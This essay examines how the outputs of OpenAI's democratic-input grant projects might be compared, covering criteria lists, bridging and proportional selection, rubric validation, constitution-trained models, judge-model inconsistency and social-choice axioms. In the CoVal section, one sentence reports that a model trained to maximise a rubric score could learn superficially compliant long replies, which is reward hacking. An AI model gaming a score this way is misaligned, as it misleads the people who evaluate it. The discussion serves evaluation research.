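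The Collective Alignment team, which OpenAI formed to continue the work, had two members when VentureBeat interviewed them in January 2024. They were Lee and the researcher Tyna Eloundou, and they were looking for an engineer and a scientist. By April they were working on the promised system for public input and asking other teams at OpenAI what those teams needed from it. Lee also said that they were bringing several of the grantees' prototypes into the company's development work. None of this required them to find out which prototype worked best, and OpenAI's 2025 survey used a single procedure.

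### Was it too early to compare?

Lee explained the programme's breadth by saying "we don't know what we don't know", which is a good reason to fund ten different ideas. If OpenAI had used the ten grants to test two methods across five topics, it would have learned much more about those two methods but nothing about the other eight. It might also have picked the wrong two, since in May 2023 nobody had tried most of these methods on rules for AI.

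We can also learn a lot from a single trial without comparing it with the others. Collective Dialogues needed only two weeks per policy, which its speaker at the Demo Day contrasted with perhaps six months in peacekeeping. Rappler found errors in its transcripts, and how serious they were did not depend on other teams' results.

But OpenAI could have kept the program exploratory and still added a few common survey questions. Three extra minutes for each of 5,000 participants would have taken 250 hours and cost $3,750 at the highest rate that Collective Dialogues paid. That team had already kept its question about trust the same in every run, except for changing "medical advice" to "conflict information" or "vaccine information". Most of the other teams could have used the same question with "policy" changed to "result". If they had also asked participants before the session how they felt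 about AI, researchers could have adjusted for the optimism of online samples.

In the equation, this would have removed the effect of wording, made $y$ the same quantity for most teams, and allowed a rough correction for one difference between populations. The effects of the topic and the facilitators would have remained, so the answers could not have been used to rank the processes. They could still have shown that participants trusted one process far less than the rest, which would have been worth investigating.

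Teams might have designed their processes to score well on the common questions, though OpenAI could have reduced that risk by sending out the questions after the designs were final. The questions would also have suited some projects badly. For example, it makes little sense to ask a weaver who uploads pictures of her baskets whether the process reflects an informed public consensus.

One grantee, Joe Edelman, had begun to write common questions. His *Democratic Process Analysis Questions* is a draft list for any democratic process that aims to produce a fine-tuned model or a policy for training one. The questions include whether participants were confused, whether they would recommend the process, and whether it would work across cultures and income levels. The next task was to turn the list into survey questions and combined scores, but the teams' published results contain no common set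 of questions.

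## Which qualities should a comparison score, and who decides?

Before anyone can write common survey questions, somebody has to decide what makes one process better than another. OpenAI listed eight factors for reviewing applications, and the Meaning Alignment Institute set six criteria for judging the output of a process. Later Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, proposed a framework called Democracy Levels. The three lists overlap, though they often use different words for similar qualities:

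| Quality | OpenAI | Meaning Alignment Institute | Democracy Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to distort | Robustness: measures against trolls and fake accounts | Robust: outsiders can't easily sway the result, for instance with slogans | Robustness: the process copes with manipulation, low turnout and false claims of manipulation |
| Open to checking | Legibility: easy to understand and trust | Auditable: anyone can trace a model's reply to the values behind it | Legibility: outsiders can understand and verify decisions and the reasons for them |
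| Useful as guidance | Actionability | Fine-grained: it is clear which value applies where | Substantiveness: a decision is specific enough to carry out |
| The right people | Inclusiveness and representativeness; empowerment of minority opinions | Part of "legitimate" | Representation; participation |
| Accepted by those affected | Part of "legibility" | Legitimate | Buy-in |
| On one list only | Evaluation; effective moderation; scalability (many people, online) | Generalisable; scalable (wiser values as more people join) | Informedness; deliberation; awareness; accountability; three measures of how far a company hands over decisions |

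### What would do well on each list?

OpenAI wrote its eight factors to choose among applications, so they apply to plans rather than results. An online process would score well if it drew in people from many backgrounds, kept out fake accounts, gave small groups influence on what matters most to them, and produced something a developer could act on. An in-person citizens' assembly would lose points on scalability, although OpenAI acknowledged that meeting online could sacrifice some benefits. None of the factors covers the quality of the discussion or how much participants know, so a platform where people vote on comments but never reply to each other could get full marks, even though OpenAI's own definition of a democratic process includes deliberation.

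The Meaning Alignment Institute's criteria apply to an alignment target, a data structure that developers can turn into a training objective for a model. Under these criteria, a long discussion counts only if it improves the target. Klingefjord and colleagues also reject voting and bridging as ways to combine values, arguing that the right value depends on the situation and that people's values improve as they learn. Looking for values that everyone already shares would mean choosing "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". Collective Dialogues, which looked for such shared values, would be at a disadvantage.

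Democracy Levels is mainly about power. It has six levels:

- **L0:** The company decides alone.
- **L1:** The public makes recommendations, which the company interprets as it likes.
- **L2:** The public process produces a finished rule. It takes effect unless the company changes or vetoes it under a procedure or criteria set beforehand.
- **L3:** The company can't veto the rule, provided it is feasible and within the agreed scope.
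- **L4:** Binding processes start automatically under certain conditions, for example when the company is about to release a new model.
- **L5:** Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes.

By these definitions, all ten grant experiments reached L1 at most, so the levels don't distinguish between the methods. They also don't measure quality. Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts at L4, but point out that the board wasn't designed to be democratically representative. They warn that a company that moved up the levels too soon could bind itself to a badly made decision.

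The framework therefore adds 13 dimensions, such as representation and deliberation, which a reviewer assesses one at a time on a "democratic system card". The card's questions begin with "to what extent" but have no numerical scale, so two reviewers could easily reach different verdicts on the same process.

Two lists may use the same word for different measures. OpenAI calls a process scalable if many people can take part online, while Klingefjord and colleagues call a target scalable if it contains wiser values when more people contribute. Democratic Fine-Tuning may do well by the second definition, but its participants typically needed 15 minutes each, and the language model had to process about 35,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per person. Polis avoids that processing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) has in mind a process in which tens of thousands of people take part but still deliberate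 in small groups. DemNext's *Five Dimensions of Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, as its title suggests, defines scaling even more broadly.

### Broad agreement or representation?

*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with six people and three comments to show how broad agreement and representation can conflict. In a version set in the courtyard, Ines, Paul and Rosa own their flats, while Karl, Lena and Omar are tenants. The committee has room for three comments on its noticeboard.

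| Comment | Who approves | Owners | Tenants | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mend the bench | Ines, Karl | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Repaint the gate | Ines, Karl | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Plant some flowers | Ines, Karl | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Ban barbecues | Paul, Rosa | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Allow football | Lena, Omar | 0% | 67% | 0% |

A bridging method, like the one in Collective Dialogues, picks the comments about the bench, the gate and the flowers. A proportional method, like the one in Generative Social Choice, picks the comments about the bench, the barbecues and the football, because it gives each pair of residents a comment.

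| Criterion | Bridging method | Proportional method |
|---|---|---|
| Average bridging score of the three comments | 33% | 11% |
| Residents who approve of at least one comment | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Each method wins on one criterion, and the two tie on a reasonable measure of agreement. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) scores a list's consensus by its single best opinion, and "mend the bench" is on both lists.

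Hafid and colleagues tested several selection methods on real data from Remesh, the platform behind Collective Dialogues, and none was best on every criterion. But the criteria don't always conflict severely. Revel and colleagues selected Remesh comments about campus protests and required every large enough group with a shared opinion to have some representation. The requirement improved representation without making the list worse on other measures of the conversation's quality. They also show mathematically that any loss in quality from the requirement is usually negligible if opinions fall into a few clusters.

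A list can do this because it can include several opinions, but a policy on what a chatbot should tell people about vaccines has less room for them, since the chatbot has to give some answer.

Neither method would do much to represent the small group in Collective Dialogues that strongly opposed restricting the assistant's answers. If it made up 5% of participants, it would be far below the 20% a group needs to be entitled to one statement on a slate of five. Both methods could therefore score poorly on OpenAI's factor for minority opinions.

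The choice of formula also determines which groups' poor representation affects the score. To measure representation across political groups, Hafid and colleagues calculate the share of each group that approves of nothing on the list, then take the median of those shares. They prefer the median to the worst-off group's share because one extreme case could dominate the result. But if the shares in five groups are 5%, 5%, 5%, 60% and 80%, the median is 5%, which looks excellent even though most people in two of the groups approve of nothing on the list.

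### Marking one's own work

Teams tend to do well on criteria they wrote themselves, even without cheating. People usually build a method to achieve the qualities they care about, and they list those same qualities as criteria.

Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that their method is promising on all six of their criteria and that existing proposals fall short on at least one. They support part of this conclusion with argument rather than measurement. To show that values cards give finer guidance than general principles, they print two conversations with a parent whose child doesn't want to take his Ritalin. In one, GPT-4 used the cards and one of the researchers played the parent. In the other, Claude 2.1 used the principles. The replies could differ because of the cards, the models or the models' instructions. The researchers acknowledge some other gaps, including that they did not ask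 whether participants thought the process had consulted an appropriate group of people, which is part of their own definition of legitimacy.

Hafid and colleagues also tested their own selection rule, which they had designed to combine proportional representation and diversity. They found that it offered the best compromise between the two for short lists of about one to five opinions. They published their code, so other researchers can try the same methods with different criteria.

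Members of the Collective Dialogues, Case Law and Recursive Public teams helped write the Democracy Levels paper, which doesn't rank its authors' projects. The paper anticipates the complaint that its framework fits participatory ideals of democracy better than others, and replies that reviewers can apply it under any theory of democracy.

### What the whole programme took for granted

Moats and Ganguly had no project in the programme, and they were interested in what its documents left unsaid. They read OpenAI's call, the reports of all ten teams and related publications, and watched the videos that OpenAI had posted. They also contacted every team. Members of four teams gave five interviews of between half an hour and an hour, and two more teams answered by e-mail. The researchers identified six assumptions, and at least one team departed from most of them:

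| Assumption | A departure from it |
|---|---|
| Participation must be scalable | Recursive Public wanted to alternate between large votes and small meetings |
| It concerns a single general model | Ubuntu-AI planned an image generator for a particular community |
| One form of participation suits everyone | Inclusive.AI tried its voting methods with disabled people in the US and people from the Global South |
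| The goal is to extract abstract principles | Case Law collected judgments on particular situations |
| The principles need consensus | Recursive Public mapped differences as well as agreement |
| Participants should be representative | Inclusive.AI sought out groups that a representative sample may neglect |

The departures suggest that these were tendencies of the programme rather than fixed rules. The list also depends on two people's reading of the documents, and others might have noticed different things. But if nearly all of the ten teams ask people for principles, even a perfect comparison between them won't show what they could have learned by asking about problems. One team told Moats and Ganguly that OpenAI preferred principles.

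Moats and Ganguly tried the alternative with a small group of teachers in Kolkata, recruited through personal contacts. The teachers had ChatGPT write quiz questions. The researchers expected them to object to examples from another culture, such as a sentence about a quick brown fox, but one teacher said this was no barrier. Another worried that if teachers across the country used similar questions, students could start to predict the quiz. One informal session can't show that this approach works better in general. Still, the teachers found a problem the researchers had not thought of, and none of the three lists has a criterion for finding such problems.

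Moats and Ganguly report that many teams thought OpenAI had little interest in the results, but only six teams answered them, and OpenAI did not reply. There is also some evidence that OpenAI was interested. Innovation Origins' *What did OpenAI think of it?* quotes an e-mail to the Common Ground team, which ran Deliberation at Scale, in which OpenAI wrote "We're so impressed by what you've built" and asked about further collaboration. Moats and Ganguly also say that OpenAI invited some teams to work with it after the programme. The two accounts could both be true, since OpenAI could have admired a team's software and still cared little about what the participants said. If so, it would have had little reason to develop criteria for comparing the results.

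### Should there be a single yardstick?

Moats and Ganguly argue that no form of participation is neutral. In British hearings about nuclear power in the 1970s, the rules about evidence sidelined activists who wanted to make an economic argument rather than one about safety. A common set of criteria could similarly put a method at a disadvantage by leaving out what that method is meant to achieve.

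The report on Deliberation at Scale makes a similar point about communities. It expects people to develop such processes in and with their local contexts, and quotes a commentator who thought "Socio-cultural specificity, not generalisability, might be a strength". For example, discussions in a Dutch town might go well because the organisers know its disputes and dialect. A comparison that scored how well the same process worked in Manila would count that local knowledge as a weakness.

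However, the team also used a fairly general measure, agreement among participants. In the post that Innovation Origins quotes, CeesJan Mol of Common Ground judged that the final test had worked because people could agree among themselves on 226 of 602 statements. Recursive Public also counted statements with broad agreement, so projects with their own methods can sometimes use a common measure.

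Ubuntu-AI is a harder case because it was a project about payment in a programme about how models behave. Ron Eglash, one of the project's leaders, explains in the University of Michigan Stamps School's *Ubuntu-AI* that OpenAI had asked for deliberation about AI policy, but agreed when his team proposed to democratise the economics of AI instead.

The team would measure its success by how much value returns to the artists. According to *Interim Report for Ubuntu-AI* (Nayebare, Eglash and colleagues, 2023), AI companies that want the data must pay into a fund. The team started the fund with $40,000 of its grant, enough to give $1,000 to one artist a week for 40 weeks. It chose to award the money by lottery because an equal split among 40,000 contributors would give each of them $1. Artists can also sell licences for their images, and the team hopes eventually to hand them ownership and control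 of the platform.

Even this purpose can be measured in different ways. The platform later had 400 contributors. The lottery alone would pay them an average of $100, but at least 360 artists would get nothing, so the median payment would be zero. Neither figure would measure whether the artists had gained any control.

### Does it matter that the results weren't binding?

Marci Harris's objection that a process without binding force is market research applies to all ten projects. Ovadya and colleagues partly agree, since they compare commissioned deliberations at L1 to representative surveys. Lack of power can also discourage people from taking part. The Collective Intelligence Project, a partner of OpenAI in its early work on public input, surveyed 1,040 people internationally, and 48.7% said that feeling their opinion would make no difference was a major obstacle to taking part in community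 decisions.

But whether a result is binding depends on what the company promises, and the same method can operate at different levels. Ovadya and colleagues put Anthropic's experiment with public input at L1. They say it could have reached L2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how it would accept or reject the results, and L3 with a binding commitment. A comparison can therefore score a method's quality even when the results have no power over the company's decisions, as long as it reports that power separately.

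### A small common core

One reply to these objections is to score every process on a few shared qualities, add measures that suit its purpose, and report each score separately. The overlap between the three lists suggests what the shared qualities could be. Here is how this might work for two very different projects:

| | Collective Dialogues | Ubuntu-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shared: who is missing? | Americans who don't join online panels | Artists without links to the organisations that send out invitations |
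| Shared: how easily can someone distort it? | Fake participants or coordinated votes | False descriptions that make an artist's work easier to find |
| Shared: can outsiders check it? | Tracing a clause to the answers behind it | Tracing a payment to the work behind it |
| Specific to its purpose | Support in the least favourable group | Artists' income and control of the platform |
| Power | L1: OpenAI could ignore the policy | Artists can comment, but don't yet run the platform |

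The shared questions make sense for both projects, although the evidence for each would differ. The specific measures would allow comparisons only between projects with similar purposes. For example, Collective Dialogues could be compared with Aligned on support across groups, but not with Ubuntu-AI.

Adding up the scores would bring back the problem from the noticeboard. If the committee adds the two percentages for each method, the proportional method wins by 111 to 67. If it gives agreement four times the weight, the bridging method wins by 167 to 144. A total also allows a high score on one quality, such as documentation, to hide a serious failure on another, such as a vote dominated by fake accounts.

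Even with separate scores, someone still has to decide which process to use. If one method is better at finding agreement and another at representing people, a company that can afford only one has to weigh the two qualities against each other. It could do so privately, and the public might never learn the weights.

The reply also doesn't settle who chooses the shared qualities. OpenAI could choose them, but it also commissions the processes. The teams know the methods best, but they would be judging their own work. Members of the public could choose, but somebody would have to design that process and decide whether it was good enough. The same difficulty applies to the specific measures, because a team can describe its purpose in a way that suits its results. Requiring teams to name their measures before they start would help, though they could still pick easy ones.

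Scores from an advisory trial also might not predict how a process would perform once it had real power. A drug company has little reason to infiltrate an experiment that OpenAI can ignore, but it might try hard to influence a binding vote on what chatbots say about its products. A method could score well for robustness in a trial simply because nobody had a reason to attack it yet.

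## How could a policy, a slate and a moral graph be put on one scale?

The teams' outputs come in different forms, no matter who picks the qualities to compare. Eleven clauses, five statements and a network of 85 cards have no common unit. But a developer would use all of them to change what a chatbot writes, so the chatbot's replies are the natural place to look for a common measure.

### One message about chest pain

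Suppose a user writes, "My chest has felt tight since this morning. I carried boxes yesterday, so it's probably a muscle. Should I just take a painkiller?"

Several clauses of the medical policy from Collective Dialogues could apply, and Konya and colleagues report the public support for each. If it is unclear whether there is an emergency, the model must immediately ask whether the situation is urgent and life-threatening (67%). If it is, the model must help the user call emergency services (79%). For symptoms that are neither urgent nor life-threatening, it may suggest basic first aid (75%). This user has already blamed the boxes, so they would probably say it isn't urgent. The model then has to decide whether to believe them. The policy doesn't list any symptoms that separate a pulled muscle from a heart attack, so the model has to rely on its own knowledge.

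Nobody in the programme made a slate about medical advice, but one with five statements might include "The most important rule is to send people to a doctor whenever their health could be at risk" and "The most important rule is to give adults the facts and let them decide". Each statement would represent a fifth of the public. The slate wouldn't determine whether a developer should tell the model to satisfy both statements as far as possible, pick one at random, or guess which fifth of the public the user belongs to.

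A case repository might contain the case of a 61-year-old man with pressure in his chest and left arm, and a rating of 4.8 out of 5 for a reply that urges him to call an ambulance. (This case is invented too.) The new user hasn't mentioned their age or any pressure in the arm. Someone has to decide whether those differences matter before applying the rating to the new user.

Klingefjord and colleagues publish a values card called "Epistemic Humility", which instructs the chatbot to "qualify my statements to reflect the strength of evidence behind them". A model following it would admit that it can't rule out a heart problem from a text message. It could then add "so please call an ambulance" or "so I can't advise you", and both would fit the card.

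In symbols, if $O$ is the output, $x$ is the user's message and $T$ is whoever or whatever interprets the output, then

$$\text{reply} = T(O, x)$$

A score for the reply measures the interpreter $T$ and the output $O$ together. A moral graph needs an interpreter that looks up contexts, and a case repository needs one that finds precedents, so $T$ tends to change whenever $O$ does. The grant programme had the same confounding at an earlier stage.

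A good current model would probably urge this user to get help quickly whether it was given one of the four outputs or no guidance. A useful comparison therefore needs messages for which the guidance changes the reply.

### Asking new people to judge the texts

The simplest way to avoid relying on a model's interpretation of the outputs is to show several of them to people who had no part in making them and ask whether a chatbot should follow each one. Collective Dialogues did this with about 1,000 people per policy, and the Harvard team did something similar with 100, although they asked different questions about different topics.

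Some of the teams' outputs take much longer to read than others. A person can read 11 clauses in a few minutes, but not 85 cards and 100 links, which is presumably why the Meaning Alignment Institute showed each participant only three cards when it asked about fairness. People who read a summary of the graph would be judging the summary rather than the graph. Long documents have the same problem. When OpenAI surveyed the public about its Model Spec in 2025, it showed people prompts and replies rather than the whole document.

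A more serious problem is that vague texts win approval easily. Klingefjord and colleagues quote a statement from Anthropic's experiment with public input: "The AI should always do the right thing". Hardly anyone would vote against that, but it gives no guidance on how to answer a question about chest pain. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) explains that ambiguous wording can help build a legislative majority, because each side can vote for the meaning it prefers. A comparison based on approval would therefore reward a team for leaving the hard decisions to the interpreter.

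Konya and colleagues suggest a possible remedy but did not try it. Several people would apply the same policy to a set of cases, and the researchers would count how often their interpretations matched. If ten readers of the emergency clause split evenly on whether it allows advice about painkillers, its 67% support would mean very little. A team would then report both approval and ambiguity, and "always do the right thing" would be rated highly ambiguous.

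People can support a clearly worded policy without foreseeing how it will work in use. For example, 81% approved of a clause saying the chatbot should always point out that it isn't a doctor, but some of them may be tired of the reminder by the tenth message.

### Predicting how people rank replies

Another approach is to test whether an output predicts people's preferences. Researchers collect several replies to a prompt, have a model score how well each reply fits the output, and compare the scores with rankings by people who did not help produce the output.

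Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind at OpenAI in *CoVal*. They started with the survey of about 1,000 people that OpenAI had used for its Model Spec. For each prompt, participants had ranked four replies and rated six ready-made criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). They could also write their own criteria. Cleaning the data left 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. One prompt asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, and its criteria include citing real pilot schemes and not hinting that poorer people are lazy.

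A list of criteria for judging replies is called a rubric. The full version keeps all the usable criteria for a prompt, about 15 on average, even if they conflict. The core version keeps up to four highly rated criteria that are compatible with one another. In the full version, the score of a reply $c$ is

$$S(c) = \frac{1}{S_{\max}} \sum_{k \in K(c)} \bar{r}_k \, n_k^{1/4}$$

where $K(c)$ is the set of criteria that the reply satisfies, $\bar{r}_k$ is the average rating of criterion $k$, $n_k$ is the number of people who rated it, and $S_{\max}$ is the highest score any reply could get. The fourth root gives widely rated criteria more weight, but not much more. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, it contributes 5 × 2 = 10 before the division. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10 contributes just as much, and nobody except its author ever rated it.

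For the validation, 982 people ranked replies to 140 of the prompts. Of these people, 685 had taken part in the original survey and 297 were new. Each person saw three replies per prompt: the crowd's earlier favourite, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful.

When the rubric scored one reply above another, the person who had compared them agreed a little over 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. The rubrics matched the crowd's combined ranking more often. The full rubric put 75% of pairs in the same order as the crowd and the core rubric 76%, or about 2.3 of the 3 pairs for each prompt.

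These two results are compatible. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer reply A to B, 60 prefer B to C, and 60 prefer A to C. A rubric that ranks them A, B, C matches the majority every time but predicts only 60% of the individual choices. No single ranking could do better, because 40% of the choices on each pair go against the majority. So a figure just over 60% may reflect how much people disagree more than how good the rubric is.

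More puzzlingly, the rubrics matched the crowd's order for only 61% (full) and 58% (core) of pairs of original replies, even though the same people had written the criteria after seeing those replies. Hitzig and colleagues warn against a direct comparison because the new replies were closer together in score than the old ones. But they also found that people's choices are easier to predict when the scores are far apart, so choices between the new replies should have been harder to predict. Perhaps people liked rewritten replies and rewriting also raised the scores, in which case the rubric would get two of the three pairs right almost automatically. Whatever the explanation, changing the people and the replies moved the result by 14 to 18 points, so two teams' outputs would have to be tested on the same replies.

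The test was also easier than the one a grantee's output would face. Each CoVal rubric applies to only one prompt, so the rubric on basic income cannot rank replies about chest pain. The validation used new replies to those same prompts, whereas a general policy or a moral graph would have to predict preferences about questions that its participants never discussed.

A deeper objection to using people's rankings as the standard is that it counts deliberation as an error whenever it changes people's minds. Suppose most people, asked at home, prefer a reassuring reply about the boxes to one that sends the user to hospital. A group that has spent an hour with a cardiologist might prefer the second. Their policy would then predict the home rankings badly because the group had learned something. Researchers could give the rankers the same information first, but they would then have to repeat part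 of the process for every comparison.

Hitzig and colleagues don't treat a higher score as necessarily better, and they warn that a model trained to maximise the score might learn to write long replies that meet the criteria only superficially. They recommend the rubrics mainly for diagnosis. When one model scores lower, someone can look up which criteria it missed and decide whether those criteria were any good.

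### Training a model on the output

The most direct test is to build models that follow different outputs and compare their behavior. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) did this for two constitutions, or lists of principles for training a model. The Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic had used Polis to ask 1,002 US adults for principles. They received 38,252 votes and 1,127 statements, 275 of which remained after moderation.

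Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups. The researchers multiplied the two groups' estimated levels of agreement with each statement and kept statements with a product of at least about 0.723. A statement with 90% agreement in one group and 80% in the other has a product of 0.72, just below the cut-off. The researchers chose this cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

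They trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the other training data, the number of training steps and the random seeds. Differences between the models should therefore come from the constitutions. These were the main results:

| Measure | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language test (MMLU), % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
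| School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness, from people's choices between models | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harm, from people's choices between models | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The two scores from people's choices are Elo ratings. A gap of 22 points means one model wins about 53% of the comparisons, so the difference is small. It's also unclear which model won, because the paper labels the score "harmfulness" in its table and "harmlessness" in its text.

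Huang and colleagues also tested how closely each model's answers to political survey questions matched those of Americans. The model with the public's constitution was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The public had asked for impartiality, so the model more often declined to give an opinion, while people who answer surveys usually give one. A researcher who used this test to measure how well a model reflects the public would have scored the model lower for doing what the public wanted.

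Some differences between the models matched their constitutions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's constitution explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. This fits the public's emphasis on objectivity. But the researchers picked such prompts to bring out differences, and they acknowledge having no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles.

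Applying this design to the grantees would be harder, because Huang and colleagues compared two lists of similar length in the same format. They rewrote each public statement to begin "Choose the response that", so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Some of the grantees' outputs would lose important content if rewritten this way. For example, turning the Collective Dialogues clause into "Choose the response that least implies a fatal outcome" would drop its exception for emergencies, which is the part that matters for someone with chest pain. There is no standard way even to start with a moral graph, because Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on one for future work.

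### Letting a model apply the output

No training is needed if an existing model reads the document and judges replies by it. OpenAI used a reasoning model this way in an August 2025 study and called it the Model Spec Ranker. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the US, each ranked the replies to 5 to 20 prompts, and the ranker ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, people agreed with it about 80% of the time on average. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

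The Model Spec's higher score doesn't show that it predicts people's preferences better than CoVal's rubrics, which scored 60%, because the two were tested on different replies. OpenAI had generated three of the four replies to represent different opinions, which may have made them easier to tell apart than three versions of one reply.

The 80% also can't be credited entirely to the Model Spec. OpenAI points out that the ranker had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably influences how it interprets the document. OpenAI doesn't report how often the same model agrees with people when it is given no document. If the figure were 76%, for example, the Model Spec would account for only 4 of the 80 points. If researchers compared a policy with a slate in this way, both might score close to 80%, mostly because of what the ranker had already learned.

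The choice of model can affect the proposals as well as the score. In one part of the study, a reasoning model suggested changes to the Model Spec, and OpenAI kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. A change could pass this test because of how one model interpreted the text. In another part, a researcher wrote proposals after reviewing the participants' preferences as a whole, and noticed a preference the automated method had missed: people would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

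### How much can the interpreter change?

Models can differ quite a lot in how they apply the same rule, according to two studies from Princeton. In one, by He and colleagues, five open models judged whether replies in real conversations complied with each of 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was more than 85%. Telling all the models how to interpret a rule, such as narrowly or broadly, usually reduced the disagreement, but for some rules only a few kinds of instruction helped.

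Those models are now old, but newer ones have a related problem. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested six models on 500 conversations, using a simplified Model Spec with 57 rules. In one conversation, a user asks about giving melatonin to a ten-year-old, and the chatbot replies that it is generally considered safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that the reply broke the rule on regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given all 57.

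Liao and colleagues called a verdict inconsistent if a model's judgment on the whole set of rules did not match its judgments on the separate rules. This happened in roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. Part of the increase may come from false violations adding up across rules. If a model wrongly reports a violation for 2% of rules, independently, it will report at least one false violation 4% of the time with two rules and 68% of the time with 57. The judgments on separate rules are therefore not necessarily the right ones. But the researchers also compared the verdicts on each individual rule, and in almost all the clear shifts, the models were more lenient when the rule appeared among the others.

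This matters for the grantees because their outputs differ so much in length. If the same effect occurs with those outputs, a model would apply a slate of five statements more strictly than a policy with 15 clauses, and the longer document would seem less demanding. Making the model go through the rules one at a time does not reliably fix this, since it reduced inconsistency in three of the models and increased it in two. Rewriting the rules helped, but a rewritten policy differs somewhat from the one the public voted on.

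Concrete criteria don't remove the problem either. In CoVal, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One of the four core criteria is that the reply should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. GPT-5-Chat got the point for this, but another reader could easily have given it zero, because its printed reply leaves a blank for the family's own belief and recommends only kindness and respect.

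### Proving things about the method

Mathematical proofs seem to offer a basis for comparison that doesn't depend on a model's reading of a text. Social choice theorists study axioms, which are conditions that a good method should meet whatever people prefer. Bachmann and colleagues propose using axioms to compare methods of public control at every stage of AI development, starting with the decision whether to build a system at all. Their paper is conceptual, with no empirical tests.

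An axiom can reveal faults that no satisfaction survey would find. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) discuss several in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of recent work. One concerns near-duplicates. Developers often train a reward model, which scores replies, on people's choices between pairs of replies. Under ideal conditions, the standard method ranks replies by their Borda score, which is the chance that a random person prefers the reply to a random alternative:

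$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\left[P(y \succ y')\right]$$

Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer a reply telling the user with chest pain to call an ambulance, and 40 prefer one saying that seeing a doctor tomorrow is enough. Somebody then adds a clumsier version of the second reply. Everyone prefers the original wording to the clumsy one, and nobody changes their mind about the ambulance.

| Reply | Score with two replies | Score with three replies |
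|---|---|---|
| Call an ambulance | 60% | (60 + 60) / 2 = 60% |
| See a doctor tomorrow | 40% | (40 + 100) / 2 = 70% |
| See a doctor tomorrow, clumsy version | – | (40 + 0) / 2 = 20% |

The minority's reply now wins because there is a similar but worse reply for it to beat. Researchers have found a version of the method that provably avoids this problem by giving less weight to large groups of similar replies, provided that somebody first decides how to measure similarity. This guarantee is useful for any process that collects free text from hundreds of people, since many of them will write nearly the same thing.

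A proof covers only the step from certain inputs to a certain result. Meeting balanced justified representation, the condition behind the Harvard slate, doesn't guarantee that the team recruited the right people or that a model will act on the slate sensibly.

A guarantee can also disappear when developers train a model. Unanimity requires that if everyone prefers one reply to another, the first should score higher. This is about the weakest condition one could ask for, and the ideal version of the standard method meets it. But a practical reward model has to score replies that nobody has rated, so it relies on general features. If people usually prefer longer replies, a crude model that considers only length will learn to reward length. It will then score a padded reply above a concise one even where everyone prefers the concise one. Actual reward models use far more features, but Halpern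 and colleagues describe proofs that the same failure can occur in richer models. Even when a reward model meets an axiom, the chatbot trained with it may not, because training also holds the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour and can magnify small differences in score.

The grantees' methods take different inputs. The Harvard algorithm works on ratings, while the moral graph comes from interviews and judgments of wisdom. It makes little sense to ask whether the graph meets an axiom about ratings until somebody has converted the graph into ratings. Counting the axioms each method meets would therefore not rank the ten methods, though a proof that one fails a basic condition would be a good reason to repair it.

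### Accurate predictions can misrepresent a group

Some of the inputs to these methods are predictions, including most of the votes behind the draft policies in Collective Dialogues. A model that predicts votes is usually tested by hiding some real votes and counting how many it predicts correctly. This test looks like a common scale for at least this step.

Suppose ten owners and ten tenants vote on closing the courtyard early, with eight owners and two tenants in favour. Two models each predict 16 of the 20 votes correctly:

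| | Owners in favour | Tenants in favour | Bridging support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual votes | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Model 1: in each group, one wrong "yes" and one wrong "no" | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Model 2: four tenants' "no" votes predicted as "yes" | 80% | 60% | 60% |

Both models are 80% accurate, but the second turns a proposal that most tenants oppose into one that both groups support.

Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, looked for this problem in data from 14 consultations on Polis, Remesh and the French platform Make.org. They compared several kinds of prediction model on ordinary accuracy and on how well they preserved the pattern of group opinion. Differences in accuracy explained only 5% of the variation in whether the predicted approval rates were statistically plausible, 14% in whether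 groups of like-minded voters stayed together, and 13% in how far the models distorted the approval rates of political groups. The most accurate model overall came fifth on the first two measures and sixth on the third.

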